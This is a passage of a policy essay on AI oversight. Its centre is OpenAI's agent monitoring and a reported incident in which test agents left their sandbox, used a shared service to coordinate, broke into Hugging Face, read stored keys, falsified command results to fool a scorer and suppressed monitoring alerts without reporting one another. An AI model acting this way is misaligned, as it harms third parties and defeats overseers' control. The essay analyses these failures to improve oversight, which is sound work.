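On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. She found that the company had not given compelling reasons for secrecy and ordered the logs' release on 8 December, apart from passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs can help outsiders judge how credible the threat looked in June 2025, but they would need OpenAI's internal messages to learn who at the company argued for a referral and who refused it.

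British Columbia's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest, which will examine AI's role, along with mental health care and how the killer got the weapons, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The inquest can recommend that OpenAI make changes but can't order it to.

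## Monitoring of AI agents inside OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also monitors the AI agents that its own staff use to write code and run experiments. Stopping an agent should be much easier than dealing with a dangerous customer, because OpenAI owns the computers the agent runs on and doesn't need the police. But in June and July 2026, OpenAI's security tools raised two alerts about the same series of tests, staff let the tests continue or restarted them, and the agents broke into another company's systems.

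### The monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews the work of its internal coding agents after they have done it, and said that it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor is one of OpenAI's most capable models, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviews the whole session, including the agent's commands and its chain of thought (the notes a model writes to itself as it works). More serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

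Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, IT Brief UK reported. Staff deliberately testing the system triggered many of these. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task.

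A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. Two specialist teams reviewed them and could probably examine each one properly, which investigators of bank reports can't do. But the low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor and its severity ratings are accurate. OpenAI's main evidence of this was that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported.

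### What the published figures leave out

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, points out that this evidence is weak if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour. GovAI studied what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about monitors that read agents' work afterwards, and knew of no other AI company that had published anything about them.

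Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer after the later filters. Outsiders also can't tell how often reviewers escalate the attacks they see or how long detection takes.

If a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, the filters pass on half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they read, the people with the power to act will hear about 36% of the attacks. The company can still truthfully publish the 90% figure.

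GovAI wants companies to publish the share of invented attacks that reaches reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay. These numbers are of little use unless the invented attacks resemble real ones, so GovAI asks for realistic attacks too. It also asks how much of each kind of work the monitors cover. OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied to coding, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not doing coding work for staff.

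### A model that OpenAI paused

Monitoring had worked better earlier in the year, when OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods and watched how it behaved. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it spent an hour getting out of its restricted environment and then published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access after several such incidents, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

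Before restoring access, OpenAI retrained the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session as it happens and can pause it. This veto is temporary, because the user then decides whether to continue, and the user is the person who most wants the work finished. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases.

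OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found passwords and keys belonging to Hugging Face among files that a different group of agents had left behind.

### The warnings before the break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it believed was sealed, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

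The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but they turned a shared internal service into a message board and used it to help one another reach the internet. Similar behaviour had appeared during training in May.

The following timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

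| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
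| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert led responders to signs of an intruder with administrator powers in the shared service | They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | They began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |

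During the break-in, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained access to five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's alerts played no part in ending the incident. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an evaluator that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

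Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

After the last alert, responders also acted slowly compared with the agents. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

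### Who knew and who could stop the tests

The monitor that reads agents' reasoning was not running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alerts came from ordinary security tools, which record network traffic and account activity. The agents' reasoning would have been much more informative. One agent wrote that the group was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and continued. The security staff saw a failed service and a suspicious account, so they repaired the service and removed the account.

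The team in May had already seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access. The responders on 27 June also linked the activity to a message board, if the technical report describes what they understood at the time. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, and agents had made a new one by the end of 8 July.

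OpenAI has not explained why the earlier observations did not reach those leaders, and says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. One likely reason is that nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the evidence. A security engineer would look for an outside attacker or a software fault, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, might not treat an agent's odd behaviour in training as a security emergency.

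It is unclear who could have stopped the tests. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary. They may have had the power to stop the run, or they may only have been able to make recommendations. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators identify who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety, but the technical report mentions neither in its account of the weeks before the break-in. In the report, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting work, which suggests that staff had been unsure who held them.

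The advice of 27 June is easier to understand if later events are set aside. ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so an alert about hacking during the test could look like a sign that the test was working. But the responders had worked out that the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not part of the task.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. This seems fair for May and June, but not quite for 5 July, when responders took a service offline and spent two days closing gaps. They mistakenly treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. After fixing it, they restarted the same test, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI conceded in the technical report that early signals "could have"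 led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

### Stopping by default

OpenAI has since extended its model-based monitoring to all tests, and all training by trial and reward, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI has also changed what happens after a flag:

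1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after the monitor brings the activity to light.
2. The most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour of the day or night. The person paged may end the experiment.
3. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
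4. If nobody answers the page within a short time, the system will end the test automatically. In August OpenAI was still building this part.

Under the third step, a test now has to stop unless somebody can show that the alert was mistaken. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Responders will often still be unsure after half an hour, but they no longer have to convince researchers who want the results that the test should stop.

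The fourth step changes what happens when nobody responds. In American transport safety, the department must answer a recommendation within 90 days, but failing to answer doesn't ground any aircraft. At OpenAI, the test would end if the person on call didn't respond, even if they were just asleep, whereas under the old arrangement the agents would have kept going.

How the new rule applies depends on what counts as a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but responders identified its cause and judged it acceptable. Read strictly, the rule would have required them to pause the test because the scanning was real, though on a looser reading they could have called the alert a false alarm because hacking was expected in a hacking test. OpenAI says it is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between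 agents. With such a list, the June responders would have had much less room to let the test continue.

The rule also relies on people to carry out the pause, at least until the automatic version is ready. A pause can waste expensive computing time and delay a project, so staff who have to order several needless pauses may come under pressure to raise the severity threshold. Fewer alerts would then start the 30-minute clock, without anyone breaking the rule.

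An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. If the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the new timetable would have led to a pause by about 13:03 on 19 July, well before agents read the stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and more than four hours before the actual shutdown began. At Hugging Face, though, the first secrets leaked three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file. A pause within an hour can keep an intrusion from spreading, but OpenAI would need a control that blocks the action itself to prevent the first theft.

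### More than a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and after they got back on the internet, they took two days to find working Hugging Face accounts.

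The result still benefits from hindsight, because during its investigation OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Testing the monitor on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a different one. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same days. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there had been 30,000 agents and the monitor had wrongly paged staff about one in every thousand, staff would have had 30 false alarms to rule out, each with its own deadline.

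A day's notice is also less than OpenAI had. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the alert of 5 July came six days before it. OpenAI lacked someone who understood the alerts and was required to stop the tests. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning would have made the alerts easier to understand, because a page quoting the agents' plans is harder to misread than a report of network scanning. The 30-minute rule makes stopping the tests an obligation. OpenAI claims only that someone would have been paged, which doesn't show what that person would have done.

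### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. It didn't, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out illegitimately.

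The agents could also have reported one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to take part, but none told a human. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its job, and another that there was no user to notify. Some raised concerns on the message board, where most of the other readers were agents taking part in the attack. OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report, which may explain part of their silence but not all of it, because agents that could break into another company's servers could probably have found a way to leave a message for their own developer.

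The investigators also found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on transcripts. These falsifications were small experiments, easy to spot, and meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs are different from the records the investigators received. The agents rarely tried to disguise their reasoning, which is a good argument for having monitors read it.

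However, there is no independent evidence about who ignored which warning. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It did not cover the company's safeguards, its response, its planned remedies, or the events of May and 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every important removal.

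The outside checks that Charnock and colleagues want would show whether staff reviewed past flags in time to prevent harm, but these checks could be slow and expensive. Even the narrower investigation grew from two planned days to six and used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of that analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators checked what they could and noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

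### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

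According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the 80 could be trivial, since the figure comes without a description of each incident. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not disclose at least one episode, in which its agents made about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found the posts in September. The company promised to publish rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

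Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The state says it received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a difficulty every major AI laboratory has identified.

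The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, which it might not, the total would be $400,000, a tiny amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is asking for court orders to change the company's practices. Such orders could turn the 30-minute rule from a company policy, which OpenAI may relax whenever it likes, into a legal duty.

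According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state's complaint cites as evidence an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Companies may publish less if their disclosures end up in lawsuits against them. The October finding also exposes a gap in the planned automatic shutdown. The shutdown ends a test when nobody answers a page, but no page goes out if an agent has suppressed the alert.

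## Outside reviewers admitted by the company

Outsiders who want to examine a technology company from the inside usually need its permission, and they work on terms it may later withdraw. California, by contrast, could sue OpenAI without OpenAI's permission. Since 2020 Meta has admitted the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic admits METR, a non-profit evaluator, to check Anthropic's own account of how dangerous its models are.

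### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

A user who has lost an appeal to Meta over a post can take the case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses a few dozen cases a year. Under a charter that Meta wrote, the company must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. When the Board recommends a policy change, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may refuse.

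In 2023 the Board considered a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Meta can't take the money back to punish the Board for a harsh ruling, but it can decide not to add more. Meta also chose the four original co-chairs and picked the first members with them. The Board now selects new members, and the trustees appoint them. The trustees may remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their rulings. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the co-chairs have also joined the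 managers of the company that runs the Board, which gives them a say over its budget.

### Counting what Meta has done

By December 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations and Meta had implemented 75% of them, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). A few months earlier, the Board had placed a similar share, 74% of 317 recommendations, in the broader category of "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does".

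A recommendation to do work Meta was already doing changes nothing, yet it raises the score as much as one that Meta spent a year carrying out. The Board does check part of the count. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta must supply proof before the Board counts a recommendation as implemented.

Meta's own figures run to the end of 2025. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, wrote for the company that it had responded to 326 recommendations by then. An appendix from Meta gives the status of 89 that it tracked in the second half of the year:

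| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed 21 of the 89 recommendations, or 24%. That probably understates its overall record, because recommendations it finished in earlier years would no longer be on the list. But it had completed only six of the 43 on policy, the area where the Board's rulings on single posts have the least effect.

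There is also some evidence of changed behaviour. Following the Board's guidance, Meta began telling users more specifically when it had removed a post because a government reported it as illegal. Turner reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. After the Board ruled on an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing the slogan increased by 29%, though events in Iran may explain some of this.

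In 2026 the Board also began to review accounts. This is a substantial addition, because losing an account can matter far more to a user than losing a post. But it is a pilot, and Meta had to agree to it.

### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which let users add context to one another's posts. He also said it would loosen its rules on hateful speech. Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as property, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It also stopped scanning for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old system had made too many mistakes, but the company published no error rates.

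Meta did not have to ask the Board before the overhaul. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and made 17 recommendations about the changes. On the same day it issued binding rulings that ordered Meta to remove three posts about the 2024 British riots.

Meta kept the overhaul. In a report on its practices in Europe, updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) still cited the January 2025 announcements and wrote that it was evaluating whether the practices in the report applied to its products. In the second half of 2025, Meta asked the Board for an opinion on what to consider when introducing Community Notes in other countries, but not on whether they should have replaced fact-checkers.

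Few watchdogs could have done better. Britain's ombudsman, for example, investigated how the government told women about their pension age, not whether the age should rise. But the episode is another reason to distrust the compliance rate, because Meta could have refused all seventeen recommendations, about 5% of the 317, and its rate would have fallen by about five percentage points.

### METR's review of Anthropic

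METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk since October 2025. That month, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

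The later reports are longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims in one section about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It says two make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

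Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. In a simplified case, each reason is a check that would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the checks fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 625. But if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, several checks may fail together, and the chance that all four miss it could be close to one in five. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

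METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October 2026. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments without changing any of its conclusions.

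METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed low risk as of July. But METR thought this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

The reassurance is therefore temporary. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm gets weaker with each more capable model. The review also appeared three months after the date it applied to. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn that the reassurance is temporary.

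METR also concluded, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had admitted some lapses openly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But an outsider could not have known that the unpublished examples were further evidence of weak monitoring. METR did not publish the examples either, so readers have to take its word for what they imply.

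Even on these terms, the public learned something from the review that the company had not disclosed. The veto may still have had an effect even though Anthropic did not use it, because reviewers have a reason to soften a report that they know the company can block. There is no sign that METR did so here, and "far from adequate" is direct criticism.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the October review. It responded to earlier reviews by revising its reports. In March 2026, it gave METR a new version of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, three weeks after the first version. METR (2026) reviewed both.

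In May, METR (2026) published its review of another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too badly framed to support much of a conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted that the risk was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. That would improve the document, but METR had also recommended larger surveys with better questions, which would require Anthropic to change how it collects evidence.

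The terms of reviewers' access have changed more than their reports have. On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, who should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that the company can no longer veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

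Anthropic soon used its power to redact. On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on far more internal data than the October review. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers could not check whether they agreed with METR's.

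Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, had warned about this problem in September. She thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that this would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Better access increases the conflict between publishing evidence and keeping it confidential, because the most informative evidence is often what the company least wants its competitors to see.

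On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and had updated it since its previous report. METR can argue publicly that a model has crossed it, but Anthropic decides whether to act.

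Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Gyges wrote this a month before the October review, whose findings suggest that the ties did not prevent serious criticism. But Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and the new terms did not change that.

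### Choosing and paying the reviewer

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI chose them and signed an agreement with each, so payment is also arranged between the company and the assessor.

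In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, and safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but thought the four evaluators were good choices and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. The arrangement is weak because it is voluntary, so nobody could make OpenAI keep the larger promise.

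Ending payments from the company to the reviewer helps only partly. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement, yet Anthropic could edit the summary that METR published on 1 September. METR depended on Anthropic for most of its information about the model, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. An AI company influences an unpaid evaluator mainly by controlling access, and it would keep that control under a central pool of money like the one in Gujarat.

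A government could decide who gets access, instead of leaving that decision to the company. One commenter, replying to a post by the Anthropic researcher evhub, proposed that government AI safety institutes build secure reading rooms where outside evaluators could examine new models early. Evaluators might then become as dependent on officials as they now are on companies. America's inspectors general discovered their own dependence on officials in 2025.

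An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to avoid review by refusing to admit reviewers. But companies ordinarily hire and pay their own auditors. If the Illinois audits work the same way, developers will be able to look for a lenient firm, as Gujarat's factories did.

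### Publishing the findings and acting on them

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. This is sensible if the problem is a security hole that attackers could use, but less so if the assessors find that the company's monitoring is poor, because a delay then mainly protects its reputation. A fixed deadline, like the one for the inspectors general's seven-day letter, would be a useful compromise. With or without a deadline, nobody outside OpenAI has to act on the findings, and OpenAI may decide to do nothing.

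The value of the Illinois audits will depend on similar details. An audit that only the developer reads can inform managers who want to fix a problem, but it puts little pressure on those who don't. A published audit would also reach customers, journalists and courts. Yearly audits are too infrequent to catch a fast-moving failure. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the first security alert. Yearly audits are better suited to checking whether such alerts reach someone who has to respond.

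Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed the largest change in who must act. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also complains there that politics moves far more slowly than the technology. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Under that plan, a company could ignore an evaluator but not a government order based on the evaluator's findings.

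Under that plan the government would have formal authority, but the evaluators would probably hold much of the real authority, since officials would know little about a training run except what the evaluators told them. So it would matter a lot who chose and paid the evaluators, and whether they could publish a warning that the government had decided not to act on. In September Amodei had described companies giving access to teams "such as METR" that would verify their safety commitments and report incidents, which suggests that the companies would choose the teams. He compared this to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to the state, and a bank can't replace one it dislikes.

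### Whether the rules favour large companies

Such rules may protect the companies that already lead the industry. Axios predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

The objection has a sound economic basis, because much of an audit's cost is fixed. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 1% for one with $500 million. Hosting evaluators also takes office space, secure computers and staff who can answer their questions. Anthropic already does this for METR, so a law requiring it would cost Anthropic little extra and its smaller rivals much more.

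Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting young companies that are not working at the frontier, and the Illinois audits apply only to large developers. Such exemptions protect start-ups, but they don't help a company that has just grown past the limit and must compete with much larger ones. There is a good case for accepting some of that disadvantage, since a small company with a very capable model can do as much harm as a big one.

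Large companies can also benefit from weak rules that replace stronger ones. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected to a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the criticism that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the company's record, partly by citing its support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. If Congress passed a bill that overrode state audit laws, the Illinois audits might never begin.

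## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. Evidence counts as strong if it comes from randomised experiments that tested whether reports changed anything, moderate if it comes from good records of many similar cases, and weak if it comes from only a few cases or the parties' own figures. South Africa's Public Protector can give orders, so it is a contrast to the others.

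| Body | What it can do | Who receives its reports | Is a reply due? | If nobody answers | What the evidence shows | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British national ombudsman | Investigate, recommend | Public body, then Parliament | No fixed deadline | It can turn to Parliament | Governments usually gave way, but not in the costliest case | Weak |
| South Africa's Public Protector | Order a remedy | State bodies | They must comply or go to court | The order stands | Zuma paid; poor orders led to lawsuits | Weak |
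| US inspectors general | Audit, subpoena, recommend | Agency head and Congress | Yes, on audit findings | Congress still gets a report | Large claimed savings; fewer reports after staff losses | Weak |
| NTSB | Investigate, recommend, grade replies | Regulators and companies | Within 90 days, from the transport department | The recommendation stays open in public | Many recommendations carried out, often after years | Moderate |
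| Coroners in England and Wales | Report a concern | Anyone who may be able to reduce the risk | Within 56 days | The recipient's name goes on a public list | Many replies missing; little known about action | Weak |
| Auditors in Indonesia and Brazil | Inspect, publish | Villagers or voters; in Brazil also prosecutors | Not part of the studies | Voters can still react | Less theft and corruption | Strong |
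| Gujarat's factory auditors | Measure, report | Factory and pollution board | Not part of the study | The factory carries on | Honest audits cut pollution, mainly at the dirtiest factories | Strong |
| Banks | Report customers | FinCEN and investigators | No | The report stays in a database | Few reports start a case; many help one later | Weak |
| Hospital alarms | Warn staff | Doctors and nurses | Sometimes an acknowledgement | Care goes on as before | Fewer deaths from sepsis alerts, no clear gain from kidney alerts | Strong |
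| ChatGPT reviewers | Ban users, recommend a referral | Senior managers | None known | The police hear nothing | One user banned but not referred | Weak |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Notify staff | On-call responders | No clear rule at the time | The tests continue | Staff investigated, then let the tests go on | Weak |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Decide on posts, advise on policy | Meta | Within 60 days | The Board can complain publicly | Much advice adopted, but no say in the 2025 overhaul | Weak |
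| METR at Anthropic | Review, test, publish with redactions | Anthropic and the public | No | Anthropic's own assessment stands | Reports corrected; effect on safety practice unclear | Weak |

The strong evidence comes from settings where researchers could randomize, and none of it concerns an AI company. The AI cases came to light mostly because something went wrong. Alerts that staff handle properly don't lead to lawsuits, so these cases can't show how often AI companies ignore their monitors.

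### Conditions that go with changed behaviour

Reports are most effective when the recipient wants to solve the problem and knows how, which is probably why sepsis alerts saved lives and kidney alerts did not. Unwilling recipients sometimes act too, as Zuma did when he paid for part of Nkandla, but only after a court ruling. Willing recipients can still make mistakes. OpenAI's responders took the July alert seriously, but they misunderstood its cause and restarted the tests.

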